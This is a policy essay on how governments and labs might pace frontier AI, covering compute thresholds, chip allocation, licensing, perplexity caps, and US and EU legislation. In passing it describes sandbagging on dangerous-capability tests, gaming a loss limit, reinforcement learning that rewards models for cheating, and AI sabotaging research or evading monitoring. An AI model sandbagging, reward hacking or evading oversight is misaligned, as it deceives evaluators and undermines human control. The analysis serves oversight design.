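| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for the most capable (normally those above 10^25 operations) | Test models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

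No state can order a company to stop training or to hold a model back. But California's law requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that it would pause at a certain level of capability, California could fine it for carrying on. Anthropic could still rewrite the framework, as it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

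The fines are too small to enforce a pause. New York's $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. The European fine comes much closer to being large enough, since it could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

However, the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has no clear power over a training run, or over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

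### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

The US government has forced a company to withdraw frontier models once, using export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that the models were offline within hours.

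A jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safeguards) reportedly prompted the order. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the jailbreak, which he said had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the department tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence.

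Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, examined these "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes one problem with them. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. The department could have argued that the answers were the export, but Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't specify any outputs. The department had also previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

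The episode lasted 18 days. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The order showed that the government can take a frontier model away from its users very quickly without a new statute. But export law is poorly suited to pacing AI development, because it controls who may use a model, not how capable the model may be. A company that could verify its customers' nationality could have kept selling to Americans, and nothing in the order stopped Anthropic from training a successor. Export controls can also disrupt businesses that use the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a business whose internal tools send requests to a controlled model may have to keep its own foreign employees from using those tools.

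### Counting the computation

Most proposals for a pause begin with a compute threshold. The drafters choose it because a developer can work out the figure before training starts. As a rule of thumb, it multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of fragments of text the model will read, and then by six. A model with 1 trillion parameters that reads 20 trillion fragments needs

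6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just above California's threshold.

An inspector can check the figure from the hardware. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would take about 69 days to complete this run. A company that claimed to have used a tenth of the computation would have to account for the chips' use during the other nine weeks.

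This threshold becomes less effective as more efficient methods reduce the computation needed to match a given model. Peter Barnett cites estimates that this amount falls by a factor of three to 60 a year. At the lower rate, a developer could match the model in this example a year later with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. After about two years and three months, the computation needed would also fall below the European threshold of 10^25. At the higher rate, that would take about seven months.

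California's compute threshold is already out of date. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than the threshold's 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

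In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. A reply there points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may exceed the threshold. California's threshold may therefore cover the largest models but miss those just below them.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, a tenfold cut. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because he thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible. But at Barnett's two rates, better methods would cancel out the cut in seven months to just over two years.

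An agency could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would subject more harmless models to the law. California deals with this partly by placing most duties on companies with large revenues, which protects startups. But a small company with an unusually efficient method could build a dangerous model under the lighter rules.

A compute threshold still works well as a first filter. It tells officials which developers to watch before those developers have built anything, and it is hard to cheat by a large margin. But it works badly as the limit itself, because a company can stay under it and keep improving its models for years.

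### Rationing the chips

In the AI Futures Project's proposals of August 2026, Lifland and colleagues would regulate how a company divides all its computing power, relying less on the size of any one training run. They would begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only internally. To enforce the pause, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to answer outside customers' requests. Any training would then be a violation, so an inspector wouldn't have to judge how capable a model was.

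They describe the pause as a stopgap. One rule that might follow it would reserve at least, say, 70 percent of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. A company with a million chips would have at most 50,000 left for everything else, including training better models. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that it kept to these shares.

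The auditors would also have to make sure that the safety share was really used for safety. Lifland and colleagues propose making the company publish all the code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to build better models would then be giving its discoveries to its rivals. Chinese developers would get them too, so it matters a lot who grants the exceptions.

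Companies could get round the rule in other ways. An outside customer doing AI research could share its findings with the company that supplied the computing power. The company could also buy more chips. If it doubled its million chips, the 50,000 would become 100,000 without any breach, and better methods would get more out of each chip. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure the models' capabilities and raise the minimum shares if the models improve too fast.

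Their alternative to these minimum shares is an age limit. Companies could use a model for AI research only once a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This is a much longer version of the waiting period in Amodei's speed limit, and it would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself. Auditors would have to determine which model did each piece of work. That is feasible when a company keeps good logs, but it would be hard to catch a researcher who asks a new model for advice and then types the code himself.

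Lifland and colleagues would ideally like a limit on risk itself, as estimated by outside assessors. For example, a company might have to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1 percent a month. The advantage is that companies could choose how to comply. A company that switched to a safer but ten times less efficient training method would get credit from the assessors, which it would not get under a limit on chips.

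A company that stayed just inside the illustrative limit of 1 percent a month would run a total risk of about 11 percent over a year. The larger problem is that nobody can measure a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. Two honest assessors could differ by a factor of ten, and a government that wanted to favour a company could pick the one with the lower estimate. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that subjective assessments make this option less robust to a malicious or incompetent government.

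They think the United States could require some form of pacing immediately, with little preparation. They are probably right about the simple pause. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to take Fable 5 offline, and a halt to training is fairly simple to order. But the allocation rules need auditors who understand a company's computing clusters, and governments employ few of them.

### Licences and the power to block

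Under the state laws in the table, a company may train any model it likes and report on it afterwards. If it needed a licence, it would have to show an agency that its plans were safe enough and get the agency's approval before it started training. The charters in the Sanders and Casar bill would work this way.

Licensing helps a regulator most when the evidence is unclear. A government normally has to show why an activity is dangerous before stopping it if the activity doesn't require a licence, which is hard to do for a model that doesn't exist yet. An agency that issues licences can refuse until it is satisfied. However, a slow agency can delay a safe model for months by failing to read the application. Legislators could set a deadline, but they would have to decide what happens when it passes. If the company may then proceed, an understaffed agency will approve dangerous models by default.

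The drafters of a licensing law also have to define which models need a licence, usually by computation or capability, so the law has the weaknesses of whichever measure they choose. A company could keep each training run just below the threshold and improve the model by other means. It could also train the model in another country, unless the law covered American companies' work abroad.

Testing before release is a narrower power. The company trains its model freely, and the agency tests the finished version and can block its release. This suits dangers that come from customers' use of the model, such as an amateur getting help to make a pathogen. It does little about dangers inside the company, such as the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. To cover those, the government would need the power to restrict internal use, which Amodei's proposal includes.

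A company could also manipulate the tests by training a model to do badly at a dangerous task and restoring the ability afterwards. To detect this, testers need to be able to train the model further themselves, not just chat with it, and see whether the ability quickly comes back. A company may be reluctant to give outsiders that kind of access to its most valuable asset, and under a voluntary arrangement it can refuse.

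### How perplexity works

A law that limits capability directly needs a way to measure it. One candidate is a broad score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many separate tests. The index also distinguishes gains due to more computation from those due to better software, which a compute threshold can't do. But scores like this depend on who chooses the tests, and a company can measure a model's score properly only after building it.

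In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure that avoids both problems. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before any later training.

Suppose a test text has two fragments, and a model gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/16, and taking the square root, because there are two fragments, gives an average of 1/4. Perplexity is 1 divided by this average, so here it is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

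Engineers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. A lower loss is better, and in the example it is about 1.39. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and had fallen to about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means perplexity fell from about 2.69 to 2.14, and the average probability the models gave to the correct fragment rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

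### Why OpenAI's leaders want to use it

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence in AI comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence. If so, the natural thing to track is how well a model predicts, which perplexity measures. He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone.

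Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the model may fall below a compute threshold, but its loss is the same, so a cap on loss still applies. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point, calling perplexity a much better guide than computation alone. Developers can also watch the loss fall during a training run and stop before it reaches the limit. If the limit were a test score, they would often learn that they had exceeded it only afterwards.

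Sam Altman hoped the field would agree on common limits and thought perplexity could help companies write the safety standards they had promised under the White House Accord. OpenAI shared its own perplexity to make the case, even though rivals can now see how fast its pretraining has improved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thanked the company and called on every frontier lab to do the same.

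Pachocki himself admitted that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. It is hard to compare between companies, and it doesn't measure what a model can do or account for improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some text is unpredictable to any reader.

It is hard to choose a limit on loss without knowing what a given loss means in practice. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Legislators would therefore be unable to tell whether a limit of 0.75 would come just in time or a year too late.

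### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed Pachocki's contribution and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

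He first objects that it misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code and is rewarded for good results. This can greatly improve a model without changing the loss its developer measured earlier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

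| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability at Anthropic, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a minimum for a model's capability, but no maximum.

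Anthropic produced the scores, but OpenAI's own graph supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came almost three years apart. If companies had responded to the 2023 open letter by agreeing never to go below GPT-4's loss, they could still have released nearly everything they released until late 2025. The cap would restrict them more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

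His second objection is that the limit is easy to game. A company can adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as good, and Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would comply with any limit.

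An auditor would spot that trick at once. But Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, which an auditor could find only by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by training the model slightly more to reveal anything hidden. Some cases may be unclear, because a company might have a good technical reason to train its model on something other than predicting the next fragment, and that change would also raise the model's perplexity.

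Kaplan's third objection is that if the law limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. A badly designed task can reward a model for cheating, and the model may then cheat elsewhere. Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

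This seems the most serious of the three, because a cap that pushed companies towards riskier training could make matters worse, while one that only missed some progress would still do some good. Kaplan's evidence for it is weaker than for the first. Flawed tasks cause incidents, which is a reason to fix the tasks, but this doesn't show how much more reinforcement learning companies would do under a cap.

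### Whether a flawed cap would still help

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated that when perplexity stayed the same, open-weight models, which anyone can download, improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. On that evidence, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Halving the pace of progress would greatly help people who want more time for safety research. But Ivanov warns that his result may not hold for the leading companies. The developers he studied were free to improve their models however they liked. Under a cap, companies would move staff and chips from pretraining to work that remained legal, so progress would probably slow by less than half.

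Larsen and colleagues support a cap despite its faults, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think companies and auditors would notice the worst abuses and could improve the standard over time. But they worry that existing models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to advance AI while staying under the cap.

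Larsen and colleagues also expect an overhang of unused methods, like the overhang of unused chips that a pause could leave. Companies would keep inventing better pretraining methods that the cap kept them from using at full scale, and someone could steal these methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well, which would require inspectors to examine experiments much smaller than a frontier training run.

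The problem of comparing companies is easier to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their figures can't be compared. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily create one test text for everyone. Models also divide text into fragments of different lengths, which distorts the comparison. Measuring loss per character instead of per fragment would remove much of that distortion. The independent body would have to keep its text secret, because a model trained on it would score too well. It would also need access to unreleased models.

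Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would verify the figures. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" besides perplexity, which narrows their disagreement. A statute could apply its limit when a model reached any one of several thresholds. That would make the limit harder to evade, because hiding progress on one measure wouldn't hide it on the rest, but it would also stop more harmless models.

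### What companies can do for themselves

A company can take nearly all of these measurements itself, usually more accurately than an agency could. It knows how much computation it has used and how it allocates its chips' time. It can keep a new model out of its own research for nine months, or stop a training run when the loss reaches a chosen level. OpenAI and Anthropic published their losses within two weeks of each other without any law requiring it.

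A company can't check its rivals' training the way it can check its own. OpenAI can't inspect Google's training code to see whether somebody has made the loss look worse, and antitrust law discourages the two companies from signing a contract that would allow it. A company also can't easily prove that it has no undisclosed training runs, because it could publish the records of every run it admits to and still have another under way on rented chips in somebody else's data centre.

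An inspector who wanted to rule out a hidden training run would need to compare the company's records with those of its chip suppliers, cloud providers and electricity companies. An AI company can't force its suppliers to disclose their records, but a law can. A law can also protect employees who report a hidden run, as California's law already protects some whistleblowers, and make it an offence to lie about one.

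A company also can't supply its own penalties. It can give up revenue by holding back a model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but it decides how much and for how long. Someone else has to impose a penalty larger than the profit from the next model to hold a company to a limit it has come to regret. A statute can impose the same penalty for refusing to hand over the logs, so an inspector need not prove what the logs contain.

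## Does pressing legislators produce laws in time?

In the United States, Congress would have to pass such a statute. The executives' appeals in September 2026 were about as strong a prompt as Congress could expect short of a disaster, because the executives were asking for rules that their own companies would have to obey. By early December, members had held hearings and introduced bills, but Congress had passed no law limiting frontier AI or requiring anyone to test it.

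### Congress between September and December

On 14 September President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Some senators doubted that Congress could regulate AI at all. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said it had failed to finish work on election security and the budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

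Two days later ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to act urgently. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) quotes their claim that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. If that is right, drafting bills was less of an obstacle than getting a vote on them, which the Speaker largely controls. On 24 September members of the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, wrote to ask the president to seek coordination with China on testing and incident reporting.

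On 19 November three House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the safety and security of advanced AI. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026) lists 26 founding members besides the co-chairs. They include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a much milder bill. Seven of the 26 are Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls this notable because the White House opposes regulation. The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and brief members quickly after serious incidents. But a caucus can't send a bill to the floor, and its 29 members make up about 7 percent of the House.

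It is hard to say how much of this activity the executives caused. The most developed bipartisan bill dates from July, before any of them had called for a slower pace, and the caucus's founders cited the Hugging Face break-in as well as the warnings from company leaders. The appeals clearly won attention and may have made it easier for a Republican to join a group with "AI Safety" in its name, but so far they haven't changed the law.

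The election probably matters more. Democrats won both houses in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centres helped them. That gives the new majority a reason to act on AI, though voters angry about a nearby data centre may not care how often OpenAI trains a new model. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation".

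The new majority will have to reintroduce its bills, because every bill that hasn't passed expires when the old Congress ends in early January. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and Congress can override a presidential veto only with two thirds of both houses. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so a strong law before then requires him to change his mind or Congress to attach the law to something he would be very reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

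### What voters want

Public opinion isn't the main obstacle. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, 91 percent thought it important that the United States establish "guardrails for AI systems", with 74 percent choosing "very important" and 17 percent "somewhat important".

That figure is weak evidence of support for a pause, though people who want one often cite it. A guardrail could be anything from a warning label to a ban, and the result as Quinnipiac reports it mentions no trade-off. Two other results from the same survey are more useful. Eighty-six percent of respondents favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were against it. Given four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development,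 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down.

So a large majority wants a slower pace, but fewer than a third prefer a stop when they can choose something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same pattern in another September poll. That month, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal, which combines a pause with a ban, and more than two thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. This need not contradict the other polls, because the alternatives offered make a big difference to the results.

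In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 57 percent preferred a ban to a local data centre with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the data centre came with mandatory safeguards. The survey also asked about oversight in general in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support for some oversight is therefore solid, but support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative.

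In an Associated Press poll published on 8 October, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the subject, so a politician who takes up the issue can't be sure of any reward. Opponents of a slowdown can also find support in the polls. *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that 69 percent in the Quinnipiac survey thought it important to stay ahead of China.

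### How long a law takes

In June 2026, three months before he called for a slower pace, Amodei compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He thought even the measures then under way were at least a year behind the technology.

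METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes at a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) gives METR's November estimate that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table divides the time each law took, from its first formal text to the start of its duties, by 3.6 months to give a rough measure of the mismatch between the pace of lawmaking and AI progress.

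| Law | First text | Duties begin | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 6.1 | about 70 times |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 14.2 | nearly 20,000 times |

This calculation is only an illustration, because AI progressed more slowly in the early 2020s than it does now. If task length had doubled every seven months, which was METR's earlier estimate of the long-run rate, it would have doubled about seven times in the European interval and grown about 160-fold. The measure also rests largely on software tasks, and a model that can work ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous.

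The table makes California look slightly faster than it was. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stronger bill in February 2024, and counting from then, California took 23 months to bring a law into force. But he added SB 53's main transparency duties only in July 2025, and they took effect about six months later. A state legislature that has already debated an issue can act quickly.

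Legislators also choose some of the delay. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so more than half of the 22 months is a waiting period after the law passed. Legislators give companies this time to prepare, but could shorten it for companies that already do most of what the law requires.

Congress can act much faster in an emergency. On 20 September 2008 the Treasury sent it a three-page plan to rescue the banks, and President Bush signed a far longer version 13 days later. That is about an eighth of METR's doubling time. But the president wanted the law, and everybody could see the crisis. A law that Congress writes in two weeks after an AI disaster might come too late, and might give officials sweeping powers that nobody has thought through. The Treasury's three-page plan would have barred courts from reviewing the department's decisions.

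Laws can also be written too early, which is how Amodei explains not asking for more before 2026. He argued that when nobody knew what form the risks would take, detailed rules would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and incidents, hoping to use the evidence to design stricter laws. That plan was reasonable for slower technology, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold during a year of collecting evidence, so part of the evidence is out of date before anyone uses it.

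Legislators can also write a rule that goes out of date slowly. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed in November would start again with each significantly more capable model. Such a law could still work when it came into force, even if Congress took two years to pass it.

### Who lobbied on California's first bill

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading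 AI companies, some of whom publicly disagreed with their employer.

Anthropic took a position in between and asked for amendments. Wiener accepted many of them, including one that removed the state's power to sue over careless safety practices before any harm occurred. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he didn't quite endorse it.

The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models proved just as dangerous. His objection looks stronger now, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less computation than California's current threshold. OpenAI had mainly argued that Congress, not California, should set the rules. That argument looks weaker, because two years later Congress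 hadn't set any.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. The new law requires disclosure but drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and liability provisions. Amodei also credits Anthropic with helping to pass the New York and Illinois laws. The earlier bill was vetoed even though two of the field's most famous researchers and one of the world's richest men supported it. Public figures have therefore got laws through state legislatures by lobbying, but only laws that the companies could accept.

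### The fight over preemption

Congress or the courts could undo those state laws. Much of the industry wants preemption, in which Congress passes a law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 the House voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

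In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan revived preemption in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created federal safety rules in exchange for suspending state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported that the idea had already drawn Trahan significant criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the draft the most serious bipartisan attempt yet at comprehensive AI legislation.

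A weak federal law that broadly preempts state laws could leave companies under fewer rules than before. If no federal bill passes, California, New York and Illinois keep their laws and can strengthen them. People who urge an executive to "press for a law" should therefore specify which law.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety part of their draft as a bill, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It had three sponsors from each party and was the main frontier safety bill before Congress that autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and it was still there in September.

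According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would also have to admit a licensed outside organisation that could see unredacted records at any time. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

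The most important power is the emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the state laws allows this. An order would last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

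Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft put the proposals Anthropic had been making since June into legislative language. Hashim (2026) compared the two texts in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* and thought Anthropic's was much weaker.

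| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Commerce licenses and oversees them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves; AI companies may pay them |
| Who can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
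| How the case proceeds | The order can come first; the developer can then demand a quick hearing | The court decides without deferring to Commerce, and must consider the harm a block would cause |
| Standards | Commerce writes minimum requirements within 180 days | Commerce can't set any |
| State laws | No new state duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | Similar, and states can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

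The two bills define a catastrophe in almost the same way, so they differ mainly in who has to act before the government can prevent one. The FRONTIER Act lets an official stop a model before arguing the case, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the department to win in court first, with the model in use until then. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it directs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use.

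Anthropic had some reason to fear giving an official that much discretion, since the Commerce Department had used a letter to take two of its models offline in June. The FRONTIER Act would also limit that kind of action, because federal officials could restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. This seems a better protection against arbitrary government than requiring officials to wait for a judge in every emergency.

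After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise it. Cimino also said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unpersuaded and replied that when a company circulates a bill, the bill is what it is asking for. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for much more in his second essay on pacing, and congressional staff now have to decide which document reflects Anthropic's position.

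Neither bill would pause AI development. The FRONTIER Act could stop one dangerous model at a time, but it wouldn't limit how quickly companies improve the rest. It also shares the weakness of California's threshold. Trahan's summary provides for raising the 10^26 figure by rule but not for lowering it, so even if Congress passed the whole bill, it might not cover some of the models it was meant to stop.

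### Expertise and capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules, or the regulator, to suit itself. When Amodei called for binding regulation in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse him of wanting strict rules that locked in Anthropic's dominance. Capture is a real danger in general, but the risk is small under the FRONTIER Act because its heaviest duties apply only to companies that spend billions on AI. A startup would have years to grow before those duties applied to it.

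The October draft suggests that capture can also work the opposite way, with established companies writing loose rules that suit them. Self-certified evaluators are the clearest example. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors under that system to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. He is probably right, because the companies would choose and pay the auditors.

Yet the same draft shows why legislators need the companies' help. Hashim thought it showed business interests winning out over safety, but he still found it better than the FRONTIER Act on protecting models from theft, on models that escape containment, and on AI that automates AI research. People at Anthropic have dealt with all three and congressional staff mostly haven't, so the staff would be foolish to ignore those clauses because of who wrote them. They could take the technical definitions from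 the companies and the enforcement clauses from somebody else.

Publication helps as well. Anthropic's draft had circulated privately for weeks, and the company agreed to change it within days of Politico's report. If executives lobby for laws, campaigners could at least ask them to publish the text.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43 percent thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, answered Amodei's promise to lobby for strong rules by saying that technology executives write their own laws and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote.

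### Money in the election

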